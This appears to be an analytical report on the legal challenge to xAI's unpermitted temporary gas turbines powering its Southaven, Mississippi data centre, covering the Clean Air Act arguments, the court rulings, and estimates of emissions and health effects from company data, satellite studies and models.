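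The Southaven turbines would be hard to treat as dozens of separate sources. Federal rules generally count equipment as one source if it belongs to the same industry, stands on the same or adjacent land and is under common control. The turbines are all on one property, have one operator and feed one private network. MZX Tech also applied for a single PSD permit for its 41 permanent turbines at the same address.

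### Mississippi's exemption

On July 25, 2025, xAI's vice president of operations told Mississippi's environmental regulator, MDEQ, that the company planned to start with temporary turbines at Southaven. MDEQ replied four days later in a two-paragraph letter. The agency called the turbines "mobile" because they would stay on trailers and "temporary" because they would leave within twelve months. The exemption from air permits was "contingent" on both conditions, according to News From The States.

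The case for the exemption, as MDEQ and the company have made it in letters, court filings and a later agreement, runs like this:

1. Mississippi's Rule 2.13.D exempts mobile sources from permits for stationary sources, and the state's rules don't define "mobile".
2. Each turbine stays on a trailer and remains on site only for a limited time.
3. The EPA approved Mississippi's plan, so MDEQ has discretion in applying it.
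4. MDEQ decided that the turbines were mobile sources. They therefore needed no permits, and a private group can't overrule the agency.

On this account, xAI's conduct looks better than critics sometimes suggest, because the company asked the regulator before the first turbine arrived and got a written answer. William Jerome, a Southaven alderman, told Scientific American: "So are they unpermitted? Yeah, but they're not illegal." In its July 2026 reply to the NAACP, xAI accused the group of interfering with decisions that Congress had left to government agencies, according to MLex's *XAI files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026).

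But while MDEQ can decide not to prosecute a violation and can interpret an unclear rule, it can't waive a requirement of federal law. The NAACP likewise argues in its complaint that MDEQ has no authority to exempt sources that need permits under the Clean Air Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center*. Whether MDEQ interpreted its rule or waived a federal requirement depends on what "mobile" means.

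The legal basis for the twelve-month limit is unclear. The NAACP points out that neither xAI's letter nor MDEQ's reply cited any law for it. The limit probably comes from the federal definition of a "nonroad engine", which can include a portable engine that spends no more than twelve months in one place. To guard against swapping machines, the definition adds together the time at a site of an engine and any replacement that does the same job. At Southaven, MDEQ started a new twelve-month period for each turbine, including the 42 that arrived in the spring and summer of 2026.

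### The argument that the turbines are stationary

The NAACP's lawyers, from the Southern Environmental Law Center and Earthjustice, start from the same undefined word:

1. EPA regulations define a mobile source as a motor vehicle, a nonroad vehicle or a nonroad engine.
2. The turbines are not vehicles, because they don't propel themselves or carry anything.
3. An engine is not a "nonroad engine" if it is subject to an emission standard under section 111 of the Clean Air Act, which covers categories of new stationary equipment.
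4. Such a standard applies to gas turbines that can burn more than 10 million British thermal units (MMBtu) of fuel an hour, and every turbine at Southaven is above that size.
5. The turbines are therefore stationary sources, and the company needed permits before it installed them.

The smallest turbine model at Southaven, the SMT-130, is rated at 16.48 MW. At 35% efficiency, it would burn about 160 MMBtu of fuel an hour, or 16 times the size threshold.

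The weakest step is relying on the EPA's definition of a mobile source. That definition comes from federal rules about how states report emissions, and xAI can argue that those rules don't determine what "mobile" means in Mississippi's permit rules. Without it, a judge would have to rely on other federal rules and the word's ordinary meaning.

The ordinary meaning doesn't help xAI much, though. An SMT-130 is almost 100 feet long and weighs more than 200,000 pounds. According to the NAACP's brief, the turbines stand on concrete pads, and xAI has connected them to gas pipes, water lines and power cables. It has also put up three structures and installed 17 transformers. Trucks can move the turbines to another site, but the turbines can't generate power for Colossus 2 while on the road.

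Mississippi's rules are also evidence against the claim that temporary equipment needs no permit. They let the state's Permit Board issue a permit, either statewide or for several areas, to cover facilities "located only temporarily at a site." There would be little reason to offer this permit if temporary facilities were already exempt. This evidence is stronger than the federal definition because it comes from the same rules as the exemption.

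xAI could also argue that it never began "actual construction", which federal PSD rules define as work "of a permanent nature". The trailers themselves fit that argument better than the pads, pipes and transformers do. The NAACP warns that a company could otherwise avoid permits forever by rotating its turbines, and calls a promise to remove them later "a pinky swear".

The permit that MZX Tech received in March 2026 covers the permanent plant's turbines, so it doesn't settle whether the temporary ones needed permits. Under Mississippi's rules, a later permit also doesn't excuse a company for building or operating equipment without one.

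The exemption saved xAI an estimated seven months, which is about how long MDEQ took to process the permanent plant's application. If xAI had applied for the temporary turbines on July 25, 2025, and waited equally long, it would have received a permit in late February 2026. It could then have installed the first 18 turbines within about a month, as it did in August 2025. This estimate assumes that xAI could have met the permit's pollution limits without waiting for new equipment, which is doubtful for the turbines that had only water injection.

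### The EPA's turbine rule of January 2026

In January 2026 the EPA revised its section 111 standards for new gas turbines. Under the rule, a turbine is stationary if it is "not self-propelled or intended to be propelled while performing its function", even when it is "mounted on a vehicle for portability". The trailer-mounted turbines at Southaven fit that description. The NAACP also quotes the EPA as writing that it historically "has not regulated combustion turbines, even those that may be portable, as nonroad engines". The agency had treated them as stationary sources.

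The rule has a separate category for temporary turbines that stay in one place for up to 24 months. Their NOx limit is 25 parts per million, about what water injection typically achieves. This category makes it easier for a company to meet the emission standard, but it weakens the case for Mississippi's exemption, because the EPA would have no reason to set a standard for temporary *stationary* turbines if being temporary made a turbine mobile.

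Emission standards and permit requirements are separate, so a turbine can be subject to the standard but too small to need a PSD permit. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that the parties may dispute whether the rule affects the permits a company needs before construction. The Justice Department has asserted that the EPA rejected the NAACP's theory about those permits. The NAACP replies that this assertion is hard to reconcile with what the EPA wrote about portable turbines.

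The NAACP overstated the rule when it announced that the EPA had confirmed the need for air permits. Scientific American more accurately wrote that temporary turbines may still need permits if they exceed federal emission thresholds. For the rule to require a permit at Southaven, a court has to decide that "mobile," as Mississippi uses the word, doesn't cover equipment that the EPA regulates as stationary.

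The first 27 turbines had all arrived before the EPA published the rule, but the agency's 2006 turbine standards already had the same definition of "stationary", including the words about mounting a turbine on a vehicle. xAI therefore can't easily argue that the EPA changed the law after the turbines were in place.

### The dispute at Colossus 1

xAI had already been through a similar fight in Tennessee over the temporary turbines at Colossus 1. After public opposition, it applied in early 2025 for a permit for 15 permanent turbines. Four months later, according to Scientific American, the Southern Environmental Law Center flew over the site twice and found 35 turbines operating there. The law center threatened to sue, and the Shelby County Health Department then approved the permit for 15.

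Local officials had argued that the turbines there fell under what the NAACP calls a "nonroad engine loophole". No court ruled on that argument before the extra turbines left the site, so the dispute set no precedent for Mississippi. It also doesn't prove that all 35 turbines needed permits, because the county approved only the 15 that xAI wanted to keep.

The comparison is still awkward for MDEQ, because a turbine produces the same exhaust whether it is temporary or permanent. The Shelby County permit covers 15 SMT-130s, the model later used at Southaven, and requires the best available controls, including SCR. The county regulated these turbines as a stationary source because xAI planned to keep them there, while MDEQ exempted the same model a few miles away because xAI promised to remove it.

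xAI knew this legal argument was controversial before using it in Mississippi. In an April 2026 letter to the EPA, Senator Sheldon Whitehouse quoted an xAI senior manager who described the Southaven plan as copy and paste from Colossus 1, according to Scientific American.

### The lawsuit and the request to stop the turbines

The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue a polluter after giving 60 days' notice. The NAACP and its Mississippi conference sent their notice on February 13, 2026, and sued in federal court on April 14. In the complaint, the NAACP (2026) objected to 27 turbines the company installed between August and December 2025. It asked the court to declare the plant illegal, halt its operation until the company had permits, order better pollution controls and impose fines.

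The NAACP asked for fines of up to $124,426 a day, payable to the US Treasury. If the court counted one violation a day from August 1, 2025, the total would be about $61 million by December 5, 2026. That is about a day and a half of rent under Anthropic's original contract. The court could count several violations a day, but fines on this scale wouldn't make a company like SpaceX give up turbines it needs, so an order to stop running them would matter far more.

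On May 6 the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the turbines while the case continued. To get one, a plaintiff has to show that it is likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair. The judge also weighs the harm to each party and considers the public interest. The NAACP submitted statements from members who live less than a mile from the turbines. One of them, Stephanie Norvell, a cancer survivor with a heart condition, worries about breathing the exhaust while she gardens or walks in her neighborhood.

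xAI's reply, that its data centers could not run without the turbines, is relevant to the harm an injunction would cause, but it doesn't answer the question of whether the turbines needed permits. It may even help the NAACP, because it shows how thoroughly the company relies on the turbines as a single power plant.

The reply has also become less convincing since TVA connected Colossus 2 to its grid. If Musk is right that the connection provides almost a gigawatt, TVA and the eight permanent turbines already in place could together supply roughly 1,350 MW. That is slightly more than the first two buildings would need at full power, even with inefficient cooling, so xAI might be able to run both without temporary turbines, though with almost no power in reserve. TVA has not confirmed how much power it will sell, so xAI could still show that an immediate shutdown would do serious damage.

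### The Justice Department's attempt to end the case

On June 15, 2026, the Department of Justice asked to join the lawsuit and then end it (*The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal*, 2026). The Clean Air Act lets the government intervene in a citizen suit "as a matter of right", and the department asked to join as a plaintiff, alongside the NAACP. It then relied on a court rule that lets plaintiffs drop their case before the defendant files an answer.

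The department argued that it could join the case and then end it, because citizen suits exist only to supplement government enforcement. It said private plaintiffs can't continue a suit once the president's administration decides that the suit is against the public interest. Otherwise, it argued, citizens would be exercising power that Article II of the Constitution gives to the executive branch.

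The law firm Beveridge & Diamond, in *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits*, calls this argument novel and warns that if it succeeds, it could give the government a powerful tool against environmental lawsuits in general. The department had little direct support for the argument. Its quotation that the law permits citizen suits "only with the consent of governing authorities" came from a dissent in a 2024 case. But that case was in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, so the argument may be received more favorably there.

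The department attached a declaration from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and artificial intelligence officer, who called Grok's continued operation "a matter of paramount national security". He wrote that the government version of Grok was one of just three models suitable for critical missions on secret and top-secret networks. He said it had helped US forces use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reports that the attacks were against Iran.

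This is good evidence that the military uses Grok, but weaker evidence that it needs every turbine at Southaven. Stanley warned that limits on energy or reserve computing power would affect the military's tools. The passages the department quoted from his declaration don't specify how much computing power the military uses or whether other data centers could provide it. By then SpaceXAI was renting capacity at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 to Anthropic, so military work didn't need all of it.

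The department told the court that the government had a right to dismiss the case and that judges had no role in reviewing its reasons. The Pentagon's evidence is therefore more relevant to the NAACP's request for an injunction, where the judge has to consider the public interest.

Mississippi Governor Tate Reeves also supported the government, warning in a letter attached to the motion that shutting down the turbines would disrupt the state's economy. EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin backed the motion too, according to E&E News' *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI*. His support mattered because the NAACP had argued that the EPA administrator, not the Justice Department, had the right to intervene.

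On September 18, before the district judge had ruled, the government appealed to the Fifth Circuit, claiming that the delay amounted to a refusal. xAI supported the government's request to pause the case, telling the appeals court that "the American military relies on Grok for targeting operations", according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). The Fifth Circuit denied the request because the district judge had not yet ruled.

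### The October rulings

Judge Debra Brown ruled on the government's motion on October 19, holding that the EPA administrator could join the case but not end it alone. Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) quotes her finding that no "fairly possible" reading of the Clean Air Act gives the government that power. She also did not share the government's "serious constitutional doubts". She called the September appeal premature and gave the government until October 23 to file a formal pleading if it wanted to take part, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026).

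Eleven days later, Brown rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss. xAI had argued that the NAACP could not sue on its members' behalf, that the state's permitting decision deserved respect, and that citizen suits were unconstitutional, partly because Congress can't hand government power to private parties. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes Brown's conclusion that "the combustion turbines are not 'mobile sources' under Mississippi's SIP" (state implementation plan). She also found that the NAACP had the right to sue under the Act and that citizen suits are constitutional.

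On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation, so the NAACP still has to prove its facts. The Daily Memphian described the decision as a ruling that SpaceX had likely violated the state's air regulations. That is a reasonable guess about where the case is heading, but a decision of this kind doesn't settle the question.

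The ruling nevertheless seriously weakens xAI's defense, because the meaning of "mobile source" is mostly a question of law and the main facts are hardly in doubt. MZX Tech owns the site, the turbines burn gas there, and MDEQ acknowledges that they have no permits of their own. xAI can still dispute the emission estimates, the need for a PSD permit, or the size of any fine. It can also appeal Brown's reading of the rule, though a defendant normally can't appeal this kind of ruling until the case ends.

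The court had scheduled a hearing on the injunction for August 24. By late November, the case updates in Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* listed no decision on it, and the latest entry was still the October 30 ruling. Even if Brown thinks the NAACP will probably win, she could refuse an injunction or give the company time to switch to other power.

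### What the July agreement did

The July 30 order by the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality, which acts through MDEQ, is an "agreed order", meaning that MZX Tech consented to its terms. MDEQ did not accuse the company of anything. Both parties agreed that running the turbines without permits "has not violated Mississippi air permitting requirements", and that running them until their retirement dates won't violate those requirements either, as long as MZX Tech complies with the order.

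In return, MZX Tech accepted these conditions:

- It may not bring in any more mobile turbines after July 15, 2026.
- It has to stop each of the 69 turbines by a set date and keep using that turbine's pollution controls until then.
- It has to send MDEQ a list of newly retired turbines every two weeks.
- It has to start testing the emissions of all 14 SMT-130s within 60 days and report the results within 30 days of each test. The tests have to cover at least carbon monoxide, nitrogen dioxide and volatile organic compounds.
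- After testing, it has to monitor temperature and pressure continuously on those 14 turbines.

Because the permanent plant was behind schedule, 13 of the SMT-130s are allowed to run past twelve months, until December 31, 2026. The fourteenth has the same deadline but needed no extension because it arrived on January 6. The three oldest turbines get five extra months.

The order requires MZX Tech to test only the turbines with SCR, which should be the cleanest on the site. The other 55 turbines made up most of the fleet's capacity. The minimum list of pollutants to test for also omits fine particles, even though MDEQ had asked the company in 2025 to keep those emissions low.

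The extension also makes MDEQ's legal position harder to defend. The agency originally exempted turbines that would leave within twelve months, then kept the exemption for turbines that would stay up to seventeen. Under the order, a turbine stops being a "mobile source" if MZX Tech breaks any of the conditions, such as by missing a report, even though that has no effect on whether the turbine can be moved. MDEQ appears to have used the term for turbines it had chosen to allow, although permits exist to give that approval.

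The conditions stopped the fleet from growing and gave MDEQ specific dates to enforce. But a permit process would have let the public comment on those dates and on the pollution limits before the turbines started running.

### Can the agreement block the lawsuit?

The agreement binds MDEQ and MZX Tech, which signed it, but not the NAACP, the EPA or a federal court. As long as MZX Tech meets the conditions, the state will have a hard time penalizing it for running the listed turbines without permits.

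A government can block a citizen suit under the Clean Air Act by enforcing the law itself. According to E&E News' *Trump DOJ wants to sideline citizens in pollution fights*, the Act limits citizen suits only once the government has "commenced and is diligently prosecuting a civil action". MDEQ never took MZX Tech to court. It signed the agreement three and a half months after the NAACP sued, and declared in it that there was nothing to prosecute.

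The NAACP's brief cites a 2002 decision in which the federal appeals court for the western states let a citizen suit proceed after a state agency had decided that no permit was necessary. Judges in Mississippi don't have to follow that decision, but its reasoning fits the purpose of citizen suits. Otherwise, a state could stop any suit over a missing permit by writing a letter saying that none was needed.

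The best precedent for xAI is probably a 2008 Fifth Circuit case about water pollution in Dallas. The court held that a citizen suit had become pointless because the city's settlement with the federal government already dealt with the violations. But that settlement came out of a government lawsuit, and a judge approved it. It also required Dallas to fix its violations, whereas MDEQ's agreement lets MZX Tech keep running most of its turbines into 2027 without permits.

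Federal law also generally bars a state from using an order to change what its approved plan requires of a stationary source. If the turbines are stationary sources, as Brown's ruling implies, MDEQ could not make them legal by agreement. She issued that ruling three months after the agreement, and it contradicts the agreement's basic premise.

Brown can still take the agreement into account when she considers remedies. Judges setting fines under the Clean Air Act look at a company's good faith, and MZX Tech can point to two written assurances from its regulator. Judges also look at how much money the company made or saved by breaking the law, which could count heavily against a data center that earns billions of dollars a year.

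The retirement dates may matter most, because an order to stop the temporary turbines would achieve less as MZX Tech removes them. If the company keeps to those dates, most of the turbines will be gone by May 9, 2027, and the last by July 14. After that, an order would achieve nothing unless the company brought in more. The NAACP could still seek fines for the time the turbines had already run.

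## What do the turbines emit, and what is known about the effect on health?

In mid-2026, the temporary turbines at Southaven were probably emitting about 2,000 tons of NOx and 3 to 4 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. Satellite measurements clearly show extra nitrogen dioxide over the plant and over southern Memphis. The health effects are known only from models, which attribute about four early deaths a year to the NOx. No published study appears to have compared residents' health before and after the turbines arrived.

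### The pollutants

Gas turbines release nitrogen oxides (NOx) mostly as nitric oxide, which soon turns into nitrogen dioxide in the air. Nitrogen dioxide irritates the airways and can worsen asthma. The gas lasts only a few hours in summer daylight, so levels are highest within a few miles of the source.

NOx also helps form pollutants that travel much farther. In sunlight it reacts with organic compounds to make ozone, which inflames the lungs. Newly emitted nitric oxide destroys ozone, so the extra ozone tends to appear some distance downwind.

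Fine particles, known as PM2.5, are less than 2.5 micrometers across. They reach deep into the lungs and raise the risk of heart attacks, strokes and lung disease. Turbines emit some directly, and more form when NOx reacts with ammonia in the air. Wind can carry the particles hundreds of miles.

Carbon monoxide and formaldehyde come from fuel that burns incompletely. Carbon monoxide reduces the blood's ability to carry oxygen. It can kill people indoors but thins out quickly outdoors, so a ton of it does much less harm than a ton of NOx. Formaldehyde irritates the eyes and throat and can cause cancer after long exposure. Sunlight breaks it down within hours, so people living close to the plant breathe in the most.

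Carbon dioxide doesn't harm people's health at the levels found outdoors, but it warms the climate for centuries, wherever it comes from.

### Potential emissions

The NAACP's lawyers estimated what the turbines could emit if they ran at full output all year. Earthjustice's *NAACP Sues xAI for Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plant* gives their figures for 27 turbines, and the Southern Environmental Law Center (2026) gives their figures for 33. In *Elon Musk’s Colossus 2 data center installed 59 natural gas turbines*, Morales (2026) summarizes a separate estimate by Reuters. According to Stanciuc, Reuters used manufacturers' emission profiles for 30 turbines and assumed that they ran at 80% load.

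| Tons a year | 27 turbines (lawyers) | 33 turbines (lawyers) | 30 turbines (Reuters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOx | 1,700 | 2,507 | 2,500 |
| Carbon monoxide | 500 | 837 | 4,000 |
| Fine particles | 180 | 236 | not given |
| Formaldehyde | 19 | 25 | 22 |

The NOx and formaldehyde estimates agree well. Federal law treats a site that could emit 10 tons of formaldehyde a year as a major source of hazardous pollution, and all three formaldehyde estimates are above that.

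Reuters's figure for carbon monoxide is almost five times the lawyers' figure, even though Reuters assumed fewer turbines and a lower load. The most likely reason is that Reuters and the lawyers assumed different emission rates for the turbines with water injection, which can leave more carbon monoxide unburned. Testing those turbines' exhaust would settle this, but the state has ordered tests only for the 14 turbines with SCR.

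The fine-particle figures are also hard to reconcile with the permit for the permanent plant. In February, the Southern Environmental Law Center (2026) said the draft permit would allow nearly 20 tons a year from the 41 permanent turbines. That is a twelfth of the lawyers' estimate for the 33 temporary turbines, even though the temporary ones have much less capacity. SCR doesn't explain the difference, because it doesn't remove particles. The EPA's generic emission rate for gas turbines would give about 340 tons a year for the permanent plant at full output. New turbines can do better than the generic rate, but the large gap gives some support to the NAACP's complaint that the draft underestimated particles.

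Scaling the lawyers' NOx estimate from 33 turbines to 69 gives about 5,200 tons a year:

2,507 tons ÷ 33 × 69 ≈ 5,240 tons

This is only an illustration because it assumes that the later turbines were like the earlier ones, but all 14 turbines with SCR were among the first 33, and the later 36 had only water injection. At the lawyers' rate of about 129 tons for each turbine that arrived in the spring, the potential total would be closer to 7,000 tons. The state has also corrected its list since July. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites an amended order from September showing that one of the 69 turbines never arrived.

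### Actual emissions

No plant runs every turbine at full output all year. Qiang and colleagues estimated actual emissions from the hours that each turbine ran in June 2026, which the company's consultant had reported to MDEQ. For each turbine, they multiplied:

NOx = capacity × load × hours × fuel per megawatt-hour × NOx per unit of fuel

The researchers had no records of how hard the turbines were working, so they assumed 80% load. They also extended June's pattern of use to April, May and July. This gave an average of 216 kilograms of NOx an hour, or about 2,100 US tons a year. On the same assumptions, the fleet generated an average of about 590 MW, or 40% of its capacity. The NOx estimate falls to 1,600 tons a year at 60% load and rises to 2,600 tons at 100%.

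The turbines with SCR produced 22% of the electricity but only about 2% of the NOx. The whole fleet was emitting NOx at about five times the 401 tons a year that the permanent plant's permit allows.

Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) reached a much higher figure in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*. They used TEMPO, a NASA instrument that measures nitrogen dioxide over North America every hour of daylight. They rotated the images so that the wind always blew in the same direction, averaged them over two weeks and subtracted the pollution present before the turbines arrived. They then multiplied the nitrogen dioxide across the plume by the wind speed to get an emission rate.

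Gauld and colleagues tested the method at seven power plants that monitor their own exhaust, and it gave results too low by a factor of 1.78. After correcting for this, they estimated that Southaven emitted an average of 870 ± 165 kilograms an hour after February 2026, or about 8,400 tons a year.

| NOx estimate | Tons a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Company data for 59 turbines | 4,400 | Emission rates supplied by xAI |
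| Environmental Integrity Project, for 59 turbines | 5,300 | Turbine models identified in aerial images |
| Qiang and colleagues | 1,600–2,600 | Operating hours and emission rates |
| Gauld and colleagues | 6,800–10,000 | Satellite measurements |

WPLN's *This data center rivals TVA’s largest coal plant for climate pollution* gives the first two estimates.

The lower estimate by Qiang and colleagues is better supported. If the turbines ran for as many hours as the company reported, those without SCR would have had to emit almost 1.9 kilograms per megawatt-hour to match the satellite estimate. That is four times the rate in the inventory, and about what such turbines would emit without water injection. Qiang and colleagues also checked their result against gas deliveries from mid-July to September. Those deliveries, combined with exhaust tests of similar turbines in California, imply 181 to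 309 kilograms an hour.

The 2,600-ton estimate relies on operating hours supplied by the company, and nobody has published exhaust tests of the water-injected turbines at Southaven. If their emission controls work badly, actual emissions could be well above that.

WPLN's claim that the turbines produce more NOx than any other facility in Tennessee, Mississippi or Arkansas also depends on which estimate is used. The Cumberland coal plant in Tennessee emits 3,921 tons a year. The Southaven turbines would exceed that at full output, or if the satellite estimate is right, but not at the rate calculated from operating hours.

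### Is it 26 times the Allen plant?

In a revised court filing in June, the NAACP estimated that the site could emit about 26 times as much NOx as TVA's Allen gas plant, according to Scientific American. Allen reports its emissions to the EPA, and Qiang and colleagues list 40.3 metric tons for April to June 2026, a rate of about 178 US tons a year.

The Southaven turbines could emit 4,400 tons, based on the company's emission data, which is about 25 times what Allen emits. The NAACP's number is therefore reasonable as a comparison of Southaven's potential emissions with Allen's actual emissions. A chart in Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution* also compares potential emissions with actual ones, taking the existing plants' emissions from the EPA's 2020 inventory.

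Comparing actual emissions at both plants gives a ratio of about 12. With the satellite estimate, it would be 47.

### Carbon dioxide

Qiang and colleagues estimate that the turbines burned between 144,000 and 193,000 MMBtu of gas a day in June 2026. At 117 pounds of carbon dioxide per MMBtu, a year at that rate would produce:

144,000 to 193,000 MMBtu × 117 pounds × 365 days ÷ 2,000 ≈ 3.1 to 4.1 million tons

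Running full-time, 59 turbines would emit 7 to 8 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, WPLN reports, based on a calculation by the Southern Environmental Law Center. That would make the xAI sites the second-largest emitter among power plants in TVA's region, after Cumberland. At June's rate of use, Southaven would emit less than the Shawnee coal plant in Kentucky, which emitted 5.8 million tons in 2023.

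The June estimate works out to about 1,140 to 1,530 pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour delivered. A combined-cycle plant, which needs about a third less gas, would emit about 760 to 1,020 pounds. Using one instead would avoid 1.0 to 1.4 million tons of carbon dioxide a year.

TVA's average is probably between 650 and 950 pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, depending on the year and which power plants are counted. The average is low because nuclear reactors and dams supply much of the electricity. But those plants already run as much as they can, so TVA has to meet extra demand mostly with gas and coal. In a simulation by Qiang and colleagues, coal plants accounted for about 28% of the change in generation when demand changed. If efficient gas plants supply the rest, each extra megawatt-hour from TVA produces roughly 1,250 pounds. Switching Colossus 2 from its own turbines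 to grid power may therefore do little for the climate until TVA builds cleaner plants.

### Who lives nearby

Residents of Colonial Hills, a neighborhood in Southaven, live close enough to hear the turbines constantly. A local coalition counts at least 10 schools and three daycares within two miles of the plant, according to Scientific American. Stanciuc reports that about 94% of the people living within five miles on the Tennessee side are Black.

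The region's air was already poor. The American Lung Association gave Shelby and DeSoto counties an F for high-ozone days. Earthjustice's *The Battle to Stop the AI Industry’s Illegal Pollution* also cites a failing grade for particle pollution in DeSoto County. The ozone grades cover 2022 to 2024, before the Southaven turbines arrived, so they are evidence that residents were vulnerable but not that the plant has harmed them. In a letter about Colossus 1, the Asthma and Allergy Foundation of America described the region as already overburdened with asthma and other respiratory problems.

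### What the monitors show

Taylor Logsdon, who lives in Colonial Hills, installed three air monitors at her home. A preliminary analysis of four months of readings found that fine particles exceeded the EPA's daily standard about a third of the time, Scientific American reports. The monitors can't identify where the particles came from.

If the sensor readings are accurate, the air is extremely polluted for an American suburb. The daily standard for fine particles is 35 micrograms per cubic meter, and models predict that the gas plants would add at most about half a microgram. Smoke, traffic and dust from the construction site could all have contributed, and inexpensive sensors often read too high in humid air. There are also no readings from before the turbines arrived. The readings justify installing a professional monitor there, but they don't show that the turbines caused the pollution.

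Official monitors can't supply the missing measurements. Qiang and colleagues found that the two nearest nitrogen dioxide monitors that have operated recently are 25 and 28 kilometers away. EPA records through May showed no 2026 data from the closer one, in Tennessee. The only Mississippi monitor with 2026 data was about 530 kilometers away.

MDEQ has not required air monitoring around the temporary turbines. When reporters asked about the combined emissions of the growing fleet, the agency said it was monitoring the development and that the turbines had controls, according to Canary Media's *Elon Musk’s xAI adds more unpermitted gas generators for data centers*. MDEQ's draft plan for keeping DeSoto County's ozone within federal limits projects emissions through 2036 but leaves out the temporary turbines.

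### What the satellites show

Qiang and colleagues also used TEMPO, but they wanted to find out whether pollution had increased and where it went. They compared the air within 5 kilometers of the turbines with the air in similar places 10 to 20 kilometers away, then compared 2026 with the same days and hours in 2024 and 2025. From April to July, nitrogen dioxide near the plant rose by about half. The increase in August and September was more than twice as large, partly because the winds were weaker.

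A second satellite instrument showed the same pattern. None of 656 U.S. urban locations had a more unusual increase that spring than Southaven.

The evidence that the turbines caused the increase is very strong. The increase grew as the company added turbines without SCR, and it extended downwind. The two nearby TVA plants would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they reported to produce it. At a data center in Abilene, Texas, where all the turbines have SCR, the same method showed no clear increase.

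About 116,000 people, including about 30,000 children, live in the area where the increase was largest. Roughly two-thirds of the residents are in Tennessee. About 76% are Black and 27% live below the poverty line, both well above the rates in the surrounding counties. Qiang and colleagues found no clear link between race and the size of the increase among neighborhoods at a similar distance and direction from the plant, so the disparity comes from where the plant is and who lives around it.

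Although nitrogen dioxide rose by half, the amount added is small compared with the federal limit. The satellites measure all the nitrogen dioxide between the ground and the top of the lower atmosphere, so the increase at ground level has to be estimated. If the spring increase was evenly mixed through the lowest 1.3 kilometers of air, it added about 0.3 parts per billion at ground level. On the same assumption, the late-summer increase would be about 0.7 parts per billion. The federal limit for the annual average is 53 parts per billion.

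This is a rough midday average over a wide area, and satellites can underestimate pollution from a new source. Levels could be much higher close to the turbines, or at night, when the exhaust may mix into a shallower layer of air. Measuring these levels would require monitors on the ground.

### Modeling the health effects

At the request of Mayor Paul Young's administration, Chunrong Jia of the University of Memphis did early, unpaid modeling of the turbines at Colossus 1. He concluded that they did not threaten local air quality if the company's claims were accurate, according to The Daily Memphian's *Professor says xAI turbines don’t affect air quality if company’s claims are*.

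Jia used the company's application for 15 permanent turbines, although more than 30 were on the site. The county permit lists potential NOx emissions of 87 tons a year for those 15, according to *Primary documents*, an online wiki that quotes the permit. The Southaven turbines emit more than 20 times as much, so his finding can't be applied to them.

For Southaven, Qiang and colleagues used a model called InMAP to estimate how much NOx turns into fine particles and where the wind carries them. They then calculated the deaths in each place:

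extra deaths = adults aged 30 and over × annual death rate × 0.0058 × increase in particles

The increase is in micrograms per cubic meter. The factor of 0.0058 comes from a long-running study of American adults, in which death rates were 6% higher for every additional 10 micrograms. Among a million adults with an annual death rate of 1.3%, an increase of 0.01 micrograms, far too small for a monitor to detect, would cause about 0.8 extra deaths a year.

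Nationwide, the model predicts 4.4 deaths a year, which Qiang and colleagues value at $49 million. About 35% of the deaths would be in Tennessee and 18% in Mississippi. Half would be more than 150 kilometers from the plant, because the particles take hours to form.

InMAP's result of 4.4 deaths depends heavily on the assumptions. Another model gives 1.5, and a more recent estimate of the danger of fine particles raises InMAP's result to 8.5. If the satellite estimate of NOx emissions is right, the 4.4 would rise to about 18.

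The figure of 4.4 deaths also excludes harm from ozone, from breathing nitrogen dioxide directly, and from particles and sulfur dioxide in the exhaust. Including the particles and sulfur dioxide would raise the total to about $75 million to $80 million a year, or around seven deaths, based on the study's separate figures for damage per megawatt-hour.

EmPower Analytics Group studied the permanent plant for the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposes it. The law center says the study found that fine particles could rise by 0.5 micrograms per cubic meter in some communities. By the factor above, that increase would raise the death rate there by about 0.3%. The NAACP puts the study's estimate of health damage at $30 million to $44 million a year. That is close to Qiang and colleagues' figure for NOx from the temporary turbines, though the permanent plant may emit only about a fifth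 as much NOx. The studies probably count different pollutants, so the totals don't show which plant does more harm.

MDEQ's Jaricus Whitlock said at the public hearing that the permanent plant could meet all air standards if it followed its permit, the Memphis Flyer reports. Both his statement and the health studies could be right, because fine particles can cause some deaths even where the air meets the standards.

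xAI has mainly argued that it needs no permit for the temporary turbines. The NAACP, its opponent in court, said in a July filing that the company had not meaningfully disputed how much the plant pollutes, according to MLex's *NAACP pushes for injunction against xAI's use of gas turbines in Mississippi* (2026). SpaceXAI did not answer Scientific American's questions.

### Would grid power or better controls do less harm?

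Qiang and colleagues estimate that NOx from the turbines does 3.6 times as much damage per megawatt-hour as NOx from the power plants that TVA would use instead. Some of those plants burn coal, though, so the totals are about equal when the estimate includes sulfur dioxide and directly emitted particles. Grid power therefore isn't clearly healthier overall, but switching to it would still benefit the people living around Southaven, because much of the pollution would move elsewhere.

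Fitting SCR to every turbine would help much more, preventing about 88% of the estimated deaths from NOx. On a new turbine, the health benefits would take 9 to 10 years to cover the cost of SCR, and over 30 years they would reach about 1.5 times that cost. If the turbine stayed for only one year, they would cover 18% of it. The company therefore has little reason to install SCR voluntarily on a temporary turbine, and Mississippi has little reason to require it because few of the deaths occur there.

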